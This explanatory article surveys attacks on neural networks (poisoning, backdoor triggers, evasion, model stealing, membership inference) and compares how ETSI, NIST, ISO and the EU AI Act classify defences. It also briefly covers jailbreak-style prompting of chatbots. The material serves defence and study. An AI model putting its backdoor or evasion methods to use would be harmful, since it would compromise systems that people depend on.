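# Defences against training-stage and inference-stage attacks on neural networks: those that change the model and those that leave it untouched

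## How neural networks are attacked before and after deployment

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Its designers choose a general structure and let a training procedure work out the details from examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. This gives attackers openings beyond the usual weaknesses of software. They can corrupt the training examples, tamper with the inputs, or study the outputs to copy the network or learn what data it was trained on. Some defences change the network, for instance by training it differently, while others leave it untouched and put checks around it. To choose between them, a defender has to know how a network comes to behave as it does and at which points an attacker can reach it.

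### Training and inference

"Deep" refers to the network's layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using a set of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are also called parameters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared them to knobs and wrote that a typical system at the time had hundreds of millions of them.

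Training sets the knobs, and for that it needs a measure of error. A loss function supplies one: it gives a high number when the network's output is far from the right answer and a low number when it is close. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Martín Abadi and colleagues write the loss over a whole training set as an average:

L(θ) = (1/N) · [L(θ, x₁) + L(θ, x₂) + … + L(θ, x_N)]

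Here θ stands for all the parameters, and x₁ to x_N are the training examples. Training is the search for a θ that makes this average acceptably small. In practice, nobody expects to find the smallest possible value.

The search relies on the gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, compares the process to a hike at night, in which the current parameters are the hiker's position, the loss is the height of the ground, and the hiker takes small steps downhill. Computing the gradient over every example before each step would be slow, so practitioners compute it on a small batch of examples, take a step, and go on to another batch. This is minibatch stochastic gradient descent, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents as the key technique for nearly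 any deep learning model.

Every example in the training set affects the network's parameters, so someone who controls a few examples has some control over the result. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Running the finished network on new inputs is called inference, which Abadi and colleagues describe as "execution for fixed parameters". An attacker who can read the parameters can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input*, which shows how changing the input changes the loss. The attacker can then adjust an input, such as a photograph, to increase the network's error, using the same calculus that the developer used to reduce errors during training.

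### The life cycle of a model

A diagram in the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) report *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) divides the stages a model goes through into development and deployment.

Development starts with the data supply chain, the one or more sources from which the developer collects training examples. The developer may also build on a pretrained model, a network that has already been trained. Training comes next, followed by testing, which ETSI splits into a functional test (whether the model does its job) and an adversarial test (whether it still does its job when someone tries to make it fail). If the model passes, the developer deploys it, and it receives inputs and returns outputs.

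The diagram also has dotted lines that run back from the model in operation to the model under development. One case is online learning, in which a deployed model keeps learning from use. When a user marks a message as junk, the message and that label can become a new training example for the spam filter. The other case is federated learning, in which a central server sends a shared model to several participants, each computes refinements on its own data, and the server combines them. The participants' data stay private, but as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) points out, an attacker who controls one participant can influence the shared model directly.

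ETSI sorts attacks by when the attacker launches them. Its "training attacks", or training-stage attacks, start during development, and its "inference attacks", or inference-stage attacks, start during deployment. Attacks also differ in the security property they violate. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Integrity means that information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information.

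### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the training set or alters existing ones so that the trained model performs worse. The spam filter is the classic target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an attack in which researchers fed a filter "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and rejected real messages. ETSI counts poisoning as an attack on availability because enough of these errors make the filter barely usable, even though it is still running.

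ETSI's own *Problem Statement* uses the word more broadly, to cover any tampering that makes the model behave as the attacker wants, including interfering with the learning algorithm and replacing the model file. Vassilev and colleagues also include targeted poisoning, which violates integrity by changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a particular input pattern, called the trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues planted one in an image classifier by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The trigger can also be an everyday object. Other researchers backdoored face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. If such a system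 controlled an office door, it could let in anyone wearing the right glasses.

A backdoored model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. This makes backdoors harder to notice than plain poisoning, which a good accuracy test reveals if the test data are representative and the incoming data do not shift much over time. Backdoors usually violate integrity, because the trigger produces a wrong answer that the attacker chose, but they can also violate confidentiality. In an example from ETSI, an attacker adds synthetic training inputs whose labels encode facts about the rest of the training set. Anyone who later submits those inputs can recover the facts from the model's answers.

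Poisoned data are one way to plant a backdoor. A developer who builds on a pretrained model can also inherit a backdoor from it, even if none of the developer's own data are poisoned.

### Evasion, model stealing and data extraction

The first edition of the mitigation report, ETSI (2021), gives fuller definitions of the three inference-stage attacks. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong. ETSI gives the example of a cat picture that a classifier labels as a dog after crafted noise is added. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change can be too small for a person to see, but it can also be visible. In one well-known demonstration, researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

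In an evasion attack, the attacker violates integrity by finding an input on which the network gives a bad answer. The attack leaves the network's parameters, and the function it computes, unchanged. Evasion can also damage availability, as when disguised malware gets past a detector and brings a service down.

Model stealing attacks the confidentiality of the model itself. An attacker may read the parameters directly from a device's memory or reconstruct them from a side channel, meaning physical traces such as the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off. An attacker can also imitate a model using only its predictions. For example, if a company charges for each prediction, a customer can send in many inputs, record the answers, and train a substitute network on the pairs. The substitute can be useful even if its parameters differ from the original's. Tramèr and colleagues carried out attacks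 of this kind on several commercial prediction services in 2016.

In data extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn about its training data, which violates the confidentiality of those data. ETSI names two forms, membership inference and model inversion. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained on a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In a simple version, the attacker measures the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the examples in the training set, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them. In model inversion, the attacker starts from an output and looks for an input that would produce it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this gives typical representatives of a class,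 similar in content to the training images, rather than the images themselves.

"Inference" has two meanings in the names of these attacks. In "membership inference", it means drawing a conclusion, as the attacker does, while in ETSI's "inference attack" it means running a trained model on an input. ETSI's category therefore includes evasion and model stealing as well as membership inference. Many privacy papers use "inference attack" more narrowly, only for attacks that deduce something about data.

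### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack can depend on what the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can send queries and read the answers, but knows little or nothing else. Those answers may include a confidence score for each possible label or only the top-scoring label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. ETSI calls the three cases full, zero and partial knowledge.

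A model can be attacked even if it is kept secret. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an input crafted to fool one network often fools another that does the same task. An attacker can therefore train or steal a substitute, use full knowledge of its parameters to craft adversarial examples, and try them on the real target.

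The attacker may also know about the defence, which greatly affects how far a published result can be trusted. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a specific defence. For example, researchers proposed applying JPEG compression to images before classification, on the theory that it would wipe out an attacker's delicate changes, and it did reduce the effect of existing adversarial examples. Others then worked out how to make adversarial examples that survive compression. The first result was correct, but only for attackers who did not know the images would be compressed.

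Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and a few years later Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences with attacks designed for each. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found success rates near zero.

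ETSI argues for keeping some breakable defences because adaptive attacks take more work, so fewer people will attempt them, and that may be enough protection for certain uses. This is a reasonable argument about what to deploy, but it does not justify trusting a robustness figure that comes from replaying old attacks. Such a figure mostly measures how the defence performs against people who are not trying to beat it. A certified defence avoids this problem within stated limits, because it comes with a proof that no attack within them can change the output. The proof does not cover attacks outside those limits, which attackers remain free to use.

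### When an attack and its defence fall at different stages

A backdoor attack spans training and inference, because the attacker must first plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control over both training data and test data. ETSI lists backdoors under training attacks because they begin there.

A defender can act at a different stage from the attacker. Before training, a developer can look for the doctored examples and remove them. After training, the developer can search the network for signs of a backdoor and retrain it. If both steps fail, or if the operator got the model from a supplier and never saw the training data, the operator can still screen incoming inputs for triggers and discard the suspicious ones, which leaves the model unchanged.

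Evasion attacks take place during deployment, but one of the most successful defences against them has to be applied earlier, when the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set.

Online learning further blurs the line between training and deployment. Someone who deliberately mislabels messages in a working spam filter is using a deployed system in the ordinary way, but the attack is poisoning because the false labels harm the filter when it is next trained. Defenders can also use new data to repair a model that is already in service.

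## ETSI's table of defences: which ones change the model and which do not

Sorting defences by whether they change the model comes from ETSI's *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), a survey of published defences for deep neural networks. For each of five kinds of attack, ETSI lists approaches that modify the model and approaches that do not. The table has 26 entries, 13 in each class. Most are easy to classify, but several do not fit ETSI's own definitions well, and one sentence in the explanation swaps the two classes.

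### Origin and status

An industry group inside ETSI wrote the survey and published it in March 2021 as GR SAI 005. In July 2024, ETSI's technical committee for securing AI reissued it as TR 104 222, the *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024). In a comparison of its documents with the EU's AI Act, ETSI (2025) listed the 2024 edition as the replacement for the 2021 edition.

Neither edition is binding. ETSI presents both as technical surveys and puts its requirements in a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). That standard defines neither class of defence and does not include the survey in its references. The survey still serves as background for other work. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), which specifies what counts as an AI threat, describes the survey as essential for understanding the specification's scope.

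The reissue did not change the two definitions or the entries in the table. ETSI added a sentence explaining that the approaches can serve to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control attacks. The list of references still has 96 items, none dated later than 2021, so the table shows the field roughly as it stood at the start of that year. ETSI (2021) warned when announcing the first edition that most of the approaches came from academic work and rested on assumptions that need checking in practice. It also expected individual defences to weaken as attacks improved, while the approaches and the reasoning behind them would remain, which partly justifies leaving the table unchanged for three years.

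### What counts as changing the model

ETSI calls a defence a "model enhancement mitigation" if it modifies the model it protects and a "model-agnostic mitigation" if it does not. Modifying a model means changing it internally, and ETSI's examples are altering parameters, removing neurons (the small units that make up a layer), and changing the loss function or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss during training). An "enhanced" model is not necessarily better overall, since hardening can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

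ETSI illustrates the test with two examples. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, updates the parameters and so counts as enhancement. An ensemble combines the answers of several models without changing the models themselves, so it counts as model-agnostic.

The ensemble may well give a different answer than the original model alone would. ETSI's test therefore concerns the inside of the model, which a defence can leave untouched while changing what users receive. Such a defence can also reduce accuracy. ETSI describes an ensemble of classifiers, each trained with a different loss function, that resisted one family of evasion attacks better but did worse on clean data.

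The classification is meant to show whether a defence leaves the model in operation unchanged. This matters to operators who have bought a model they cannot retrain or installed one on devices that are hard to update. The classification does not indicate how much access the defender needs, which varies among model-agnostic defences. Some need only to query the model, but ETSI also includes a detector of adversarial examples that reads the network's internal values just before the final layer, and a method of disarming triggers that needs both the model and its training data.

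### The five attacks and their defences

In this version of the table, a short explanation follows each of ETSI's labels.

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave the model unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (training stage) | *Enhance data quality*: collect examples from controlled sources and check how good they are. *Data sanitisation*: find harmful examples and remove them before training. *Block poisoning*: turn off online learning, or limit how far unusual examples can pull the parameters. | *Output restoration*: combine several models so that the others can outvote a poisoned one. |
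| Backdoor (training stage) | *Enhance data quality* and *data sanitisation*: as for poisoning. *Trigger detection*: look for triggers in the training data, then retrain without them. *Model restoration*: remove the backdoor from the network by retraining it or cutting out neurons. | *Trigger detection*: look for triggers in incoming inputs. *Trigger deactivation*: mask or clean the part of an input that may hold a trigger. *Backdoor detection*: examine or query the model to learn whether it has a backdoor. |
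| Evasion (inference stage) | *Data preprocessing*: transform the data so that small malicious changes have less effect. *Model hardening*: train the model to resist altered inputs. *Robustness evaluation*: measure how well it resists them. | *Adversarial example detection*: flag altered inputs. *Input restoration*: undo the alteration before classification. *Output restoration*: combine several models, in the hope that one adversarial example will not fool them all. |
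| Model stealing (inference stage) | *IP management*: train a watermark into the model, so that its owner can recognise a copy. | *Limit the number of queries*. *Stealing detection*: watch for patterns of queries typical of copying. *Output obfuscation*: round or blur the answers. *Fingerprinting*: find inputs on which the model and its copies give telltale answers. |
| Data extraction (inference stage) | *Embed data privacy*: train on a version of the data that reveals less about individuals. *Training with privacy*: limit what the model can give away about any one record. | *Limit the number of queries*. *Obfuscated confidence scores*: blur the scores that accompany an answer. |

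The two classes are balanced across the table but not within each row. Against poisoning, ETSI lists three defences that change the model and one that does not. The damage in a poisoned model is in its parameters, so once the model is in service, an operator who cannot change them can do little except combine it with other models. ETSI doubts that this will help where it is most needed, because the other models must be trained on different data, and finding enough trustworthy data is the basic problem in heavily attacked applications such as spam filtering.

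Against model stealing, the balance is reversed, with one defence that changes the model and four that do not. An attacker who copies a model by querying it works entirely through the interface, and the defender can work there too, by limiting queries, monitoring them, or making the answers less informative. The one defence that changes the model, watermarking, provides evidence of copying but does not prevent it. The developer trains the model to give chosen answers to secret inputs, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor, and later tries those inputs on a suspected copy. If the thief keeps the copy private, the developer has nothing to test. Fingerprinting provides similar evidence without retraining, because the developer searches the finished model for suitable inputs.

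In the backdoor row, "trigger detection" appears in both columns because a defender can look for triggers either before or after deployment.

The only kind of model theft the table covers is theft through queries. For theft by reading parameters from a device's memory or a side channel, ETSI recommends the usual protections for confidential data, such as encryption and secure hardware.

A defender also cannot pick one entry from each row and assume they will work together. ETSI notes that researchers are still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with one another.

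### Accuracy, overhead and robustness

ETSI compares defences by accuracy (how well the protected model does its ordinary job), overhead (the extra work the defence requires) and robustness (how well the model holds up under attack). It introduces these criteria for training-stage attacks and applies them less formally to other attacks.

A defence that does well on one measure often does badly on another. Pruning a network, which means removing its less important neurons, makes a backdoor harder to plant but reduces accuracy somewhat. An early data-filtering defence against poisoning has a large overhead because it trains the model with and without each example to see whether the example does harm. Gradient shaping, another defence against poisoning, reduces unusually large gradients during training. It adds almost no overhead, but according to ETSI it does not stop the strongest attacks.

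Defences that change the model also tend to add work during training, while those that leave it untouched tend to add work at each query. Adversarial training multiplies the training time by a factor that depends on how much robustness the developer wants, but the finished model answers queries as quickly as before. A check on incoming inputs has to run every time. ETSI notes that most methods for detecting triggers at deployment need several queries to the model to judge one input, which could multiply the running cost of a busy service. There are exceptions on both sides. A spam filter that needs frequent updates also needs a constant supply of checked data, and many detectors that leave the protected model unchanged are themselves models that need training.

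ETSI makes these comparisons in words and draws on papers that used different datasets and attacks, so its survey can't be used to rank the defences. Robustness is the hardest criterion to apply because it depends on the attacker. For example, ETSI reports that PRADA, which monitors for unusual patterns of queries, detected every earlier model-stealing attack without a false alarm, but that an attacker can evade it by imitating ordinary users' queries.

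### Entries that fit the definitions badly

ETSI counts data filtering as enhancement, although its examples of internal change do not include changes to the data, and a developer who removes suspicious examples before training may not yet have a model to alter. ETSI's reason is presumably that different training data lead to different parameters. A better reason, given the classification's purpose, is that filtering does nothing for a finished model unless the developer trains it again. This suggests a practical way to read ETSI's test, in which a method counts as enhancement if a defender cannot apply it to a finished model without changing that model. Data filtering meets this condition, so the entry belongs where ETSI put it.

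Protecting the data supply chain gets the same classification, and the table lists it under enhancement. In the 2021 edition's text on backdoors, however, ETSI discusses it under both classes. The passage on defences that leave the model alone begins: "One model-agnostic method is to increase the quality of training data". The definitions do not allow a measure to belong to both classes. A rule about who may edit a dataset does not change the training procedure, which is some reason to call it model-agnostic, but the same is true of filtering, which ETSI never treats as model-agnostic.

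Robustness evaluation involves attacking a model to see how well it resists. ETSI lists it under enhancement, while acknowledging that "Evaluation itself does not modify the addressed model", because a developer can alternate between testing and hardening until the model is robust enough. A developer may also retrain a model after inspecting it for backdoors, yet ETSI puts backdoor detection in the other column.

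ETSI classifies Neural Cleanse more carefully. This method first works out what trigger would set off a backdoor in a model, then retrains the model to ignore that trigger. ETSI lists the first step as a model-agnostic way to detect backdoors and the full procedure as a way to restore the model. The evasion row would be consistent if ETSI had separated evaluation from hardening in the same way.

ETSI also classes some operations differently depending on where they come up in the survey. Reducing the number of colours in an image appears under enhancement as data preprocessing, and under model-agnostic defences as a way to detect adversarial examples. JPEG compression appears only under enhancement, although an operator can compress images before they reach a finished classifier without changing the classifier. Adding random noise to the training data counts as enhancement when ETSI discusses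 certified defences, but as model-agnostic when the noise is used to make the members of an ensemble differ. The noise does give those members different parameters, but ETSI seems to regard combining the models as the defence and how each one was produced as a separate matter.

Defences used during development usually change the model, and those used in deployment usually do not. ETSI acknowledges that online learning is an exception, because an operator can change a model in service if it is still learning. ETSI lists switching online learning off as one way to block poisoning, and classes this as enhancement too, even though it stops the model from changing.

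### A sentence with the classes swapped

In clause 4.2, when explaining the purpose of the classification, ETSI notes that updating a deployed model is sometimes impossible and concludes that "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible". But ETSI defines model-enhancement mitigations as those that modify the model, so the drafters presumably meant "model-agnostic".

Even when nobody can update the model after release, enhancement is not the *only* option, since the operator can still screen inputs, limit queries or blur outputs. The sentence could be read as sensible advice to developers to build in protection beforehand, but that reading does not justify "only", and it fits poorly with the surrounding text. A few lines later, ETSI presents online learning as a special case in which a deployed model can be enhanced, which implies that ordinarily it cannot. In its discussion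 of Neural Cleanse, ETSI also points out that retraining is unavailable at the deployment stage, while the search for triggers can still help.

ETSI's 2024 edition still contains the sentence word for word. The error matters because it appears just before the table, in the instructions for using it. Anyone who followed them literally would skip all 13 entries that suit a model they cannot change and choose from the other 13, most of which require changing it. With the word corrected, the advice is sound, but the suitable entries are unevenly spread across attacks, with four for model stealing and only one for poisoning.

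### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

In machine learning research, "model-agnostic" often describes a method that works with many kinds of model, whether or not it leaves a given model unchanged. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use the term this way for BagFlip, a certified defence against poisoning and backdoors. BagFlip trains many classifiers on random samples of the training data, adds noise to the training examples and to the inputs at test time, and takes a vote among the classifiers. It works with different learning algorithms, but an operator who has only a finished model would have to train new classifiers to use it. ETSI counts ensembles as model-agnostic, so BagFlip's place in the table is debatable, and NIST's use of the term does not settle it.

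A defence can be model-agnostic in the research sense but not in ETSI's, or the reverse. Adversarial training works with a wide range of network designs, so it is fairly model-agnostic in the research sense, but it is ETSI's standard example of a defence that changes the model. ETSI's model-agnostic defences include a detector that identifies adversarial examples from the outputs of a network's convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The detector leaves the classifier unchanged but cannot be used with a network that lacks such layers. Rounding confidence scores also leaves the model unchanged, but ETSI reports that it makes decision trees (models that sort inputs through a series of simple questions) harder to copy and fails for some other kinds of model.

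Both meanings apply to two papers in ETSI's list of references that have "model-agnostic" in their titles. One method covers parts of an image to find a backdoor trigger, and the other adds random changes to an input to test whether the model's answer is unstable. Both leave a finished classifier unchanged, and neither requires a particular network design. But a defender who cannot change a model still needs to check whether a method called "model-agnostic" involves retraining.

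## How NIST, ISO and European law sort the same defences

NIST sorts defences by what an attacker wants and can do, and ISO sorts them by threat. ETSI's later standard, EN 304 223, sorts them by the phase of an AI project, and the EU's AI Act by what a measure does about an attack. None of these schemes sorts defences by whether they change the model, so a technique with one clear place in ETSI's earlier table can appear under several headings elsewhere, or under none.

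### Sorting by what the attacker wants and can do

NIST published its taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. In it, Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive ones, which classify or score inputs as a spam filter does, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. They then classify attacks on each type by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

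NIST groups attacks on predictive systems by whether the attacker aims to break availability, integrity or privacy. It uses "privacy" for the model's secrets as well as those of the people in its training data, so it classes model theft as a privacy attack, where ETSI speaks of confidentiality. For generative systems NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get past the system owner's restrictions, for instance by wording a request so that a chatbot gives instructions it would normally refuse to give.

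NIST lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can supply training examples but cannot choose the labels, such as someone who submits a file to a malware service that does its own labelling. For generative systems NIST adds control of resources, meaning web pages or documents that the model reads while it works.

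An attacker's goal and capability together indicate which attacks are possible. An attacker who can only send queries and wants to break availability can mount an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make the model slow or expensive to run. An attacker with the same access who wants private information can try property inference, for example to estimate what share of the training records has a sensitive attribute. ETSI's table has no row for energy-latency attacks, and property inference does not appear in it.

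Each attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and some attacks appear under more than one goal. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error in the document, on the page where the index of codes begins, so it is worth checking for corrections before citing a code.

Vassilev and colleagues list defences for each attack after describing the attacks, but they don't mark which defences change the model. For evasion, they list adversarial training, randomised smoothing (adding random noise to an input and returning the model's most likely answer) and formal verification (proving mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer). Adversarial training produces a new model, smoothing can be added around an existing classifier, and verification only examines one. They also attribute extra computation "during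 training" to all three, although smoothing has to run the model many times for each input once it is in use.

NIST and ETSI classify voting among several models differently. NIST lists it under "robust training", as a change to the training algorithm, whereas ETSI treats such ensembles as a defence that leaves the model unchanged.

The argument for starting with the attacker is that a defender can rule out much of the list before thinking about defences. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own scans and lets other hospitals use it over the internet. Outsiders can query the classifier with inputs they choose, so evasion, model theft and privacy attacks are the immediate concerns. Poisoning requires access to the hospital's data or code, which its ordinary security staff are responsible for protecting. New attacks are also easy to classify, since most combine goals and capabilities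 already on the list. But in the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the attacks and the weaknesses of the available defences.

### Sorting by when the defender acts

For one family of attacks NIST does sort the defences. In a direct prompting attack, the user of a generative model writes the malicious input, or prompt. Vassilev and colleagues arrange the defences against this by the point at which a developer or operator applies them:

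- *Pre-training and post-training.* Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and post-training adjusts its behaviour afterwards. Developers can add safety training at either stage, or train the model on attacks.
- *Evaluation.* Developers can run automated tests, hire experts to attack the model or pay outsiders who report weaknesses. The results may understate the danger from attackers with more time or luck.
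- *Deployment.* Operators can mark off the user's text from their own instructions, paraphrase it, or have a separate model screen inputs and outputs. They can also combine the answers to several altered copies of a prompt, ban abusive users, or restrict the number of queries.

NIST's division is close to ETSI's, since the training measures change the model and most of the deployment measures are added around it. NIST treats evaluation separately, which avoids ETSI's awkward decision to count testing as a change to the model. The two divisions do not match exactly, because NIST's deployment measures include repairing a weakness after a successful attack, which could well require retraining.

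NIST also includes "indirect" mitigations, in which designers assume that malicious users will get malicious output from the model, because current models remain highly vulnerable to direct attacks. For example, a company might deny a chatbot access to customer records so that a successful attacker can't use it to steal them.

The same heading also covers removing dangerous material from the training data, "unlearning" (altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge) and watermarking generated content so that people can trace it. Some of these change the model and some do not, but they belong together because each limits the damage from a successful attack. ETSI's table includes few defences of this kind, since most of its entries aim to stop or detect an attack.

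ETSI's own standard, EN 304 223, groups its 13 principles by phase, with four for secure design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of a system's life. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice.

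The principles contain numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most principles also assign primary responsibility to developers, system operators (organisations that deploy or maintain a system) or data custodians (those who control permissions for the data and look after its integrity). For instance, developers must document where they got public training data, because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record lets developers check whether a reported attack reached their dataset.

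This arrangement suits managers and auditors, who need to know who is responsible for each task and when it is due. The provisions mostly describe results and leave the choice of technique open. For threats, ETSI refers readers to other publications, including the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy.

Even so, some provisions affect the choice between changing a model and building around it. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, so retraining a model already in service means testing it again. Where updates are impossible, developers must have other plans for reducing the risk, which will often be measures outside the model. ETSI also recommends that developers and operators monitor a system's internal states where this would help with security. This monitoring leaves the model unchanged, but an operator who can only query someone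 else's model cannot do it.

### Sorting by threat and by asset

ISO/IEC 27090 is the newest of these documents. The catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), gives the publication date as 14 October 2026 and reproduces the official scope. The standard covers security threats specific to AI systems. It is meant to help organisations of any size that develop or use these systems understand what the threats can lead to throughout a system's life, and how to detect and mitigate them.

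According to the *ISO/IEC 27090* page on ISO27001security, an independent website on security standards, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection. Each has about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets an organisation needs to protect, such as training data or the model itself. Another covers AI versions of conventional attacks.

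The main clause on defences is titled "Mitigations and their interactions with threats and other applied mitigations". This is promising, because defenders usually need several measures at once and ETSI's survey leaves open how they interact. Unlike NIST and ETSI, ISO charges for its text, which makes it hard to judge how far it has got with this problem. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the final draft, lists a price from €233.60. The public descriptions name the threats and the main headings but not the individual defences, and no heading refers to whether a defence changes the model.

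The closest free material is the OWASP AI Exchange, an open collection of AI security guidance. Rob van der Veer's 2024 slides list the ISO 27090 project among the Exchange's active liaisons. They separate threats during development from threats at runtime, and give a category of their own to "threats through use", which an attacker carries out through the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. The slides give some idea of the thinking around the project, but the published standard may well be arranged differently.

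A catalogue of threats suits an organisation that already runs a security programme and wants to add AI to it. Staff can look up model stealing much as they would any other theft, and use the annex on assets to link it to their existing inventory. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders, and points out that it is written for the owner of an AI system. Much of what NIST calls misuse, where the victims are people other than the owner, therefore seems to fall outside the standard.

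### Sorting by what a measure does about an attack

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment or medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph covers attacks. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out, the systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these problems:

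- data poisoning, meaning manipulation of the training dataset;
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list does not name backdoors or model theft. A backdoor would fall under data or model poisoning, depending on how it got in, and model theft is presumably a confidentiality attack. Recital 76, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, instead groups attacks by the asset they target. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it gives data poisoning as an attack on training data, and adversarial attacks and membership inference as attacks on trained models. It also mentions weaknesses in the underlying computer systems.

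Machine learning researchers commonly use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial examples. The Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and in Article 15 it uses "robustness" mainly to mean coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which it suggests backup systems. A research paper's robustness figures may therefore be evidence about the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

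ETSI added a sentence to the 2024 edition of its survey that uses the same five verbs in the same order. That edition came out a few weeks after the EU adopted the Act, so ETSI presumably took them from there. In the Act the verbs are part of a duty, and a provider has to consider all of them, whereas ETSI uses them to describe what the defences can be used for. The survey still arranges its chapters by attack and then by whether the defence changes the model. The new sentence does not make any entry in the table sufficient for compliance.

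The Act does not define the verbs either. Filtering a dataset is clearly prevention, and screening inputs for triggers is detection. Retraining a model to remove a backdoor could be a response or a resolution, and it is unclear what "control for" adds. The law firm Lewis Silkin complained that the Act does little to explain the attacks or which measures would be appropriate, and suggested looking to the United States until the EU gives more guidance. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, is meant to supply specifications for high-risk systems, but its published scope largely repeats the wording of Article 15(5).

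Sorting defences this way still has advantages. A duty to prevent and detect attacks can stay in force while the methods change, whereas a law that prescribed adversarial training would be out of date as soon as something better appeared. The verbs also make gaps easier to see. A provider that has trained its model to resist altered inputs has worked on prevention, but may have no way to detect an attack that succeeds and no plan for responding to it.

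Providers now have more time to work this out. The National Law Review reported that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it took effect. The law moved the start of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, was originally 2 August 2027. It is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both new dates apply to Article 15, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* confirms.

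### Adversarial training and a query limit in each scheme

Two simple defences show how much the schemes differ. Adversarial training changes the model, while a query limit restricts how often, or how many times in total, a user can call it.

| Scheme | Adversarial training | Query limit |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's table of defences | Under evasion, as a defence that changes the model | Under model stealing and data extraction, as a defence that leaves it unchanged |
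| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST), predictive AI | Under evasion | Under model extraction |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST), generative AI | Under direct prompting, as a measure taken in training | Under direct prompting, as a restriction at deployment |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Probably under evasion; no public list of defences | Probably under model stealing; no public list of defences |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Not named; one way to meet a requirement under secure design | Named as an example under secure development |
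| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Not named; can help prevent evasion | Not named; can help prevent confidentiality attacks |

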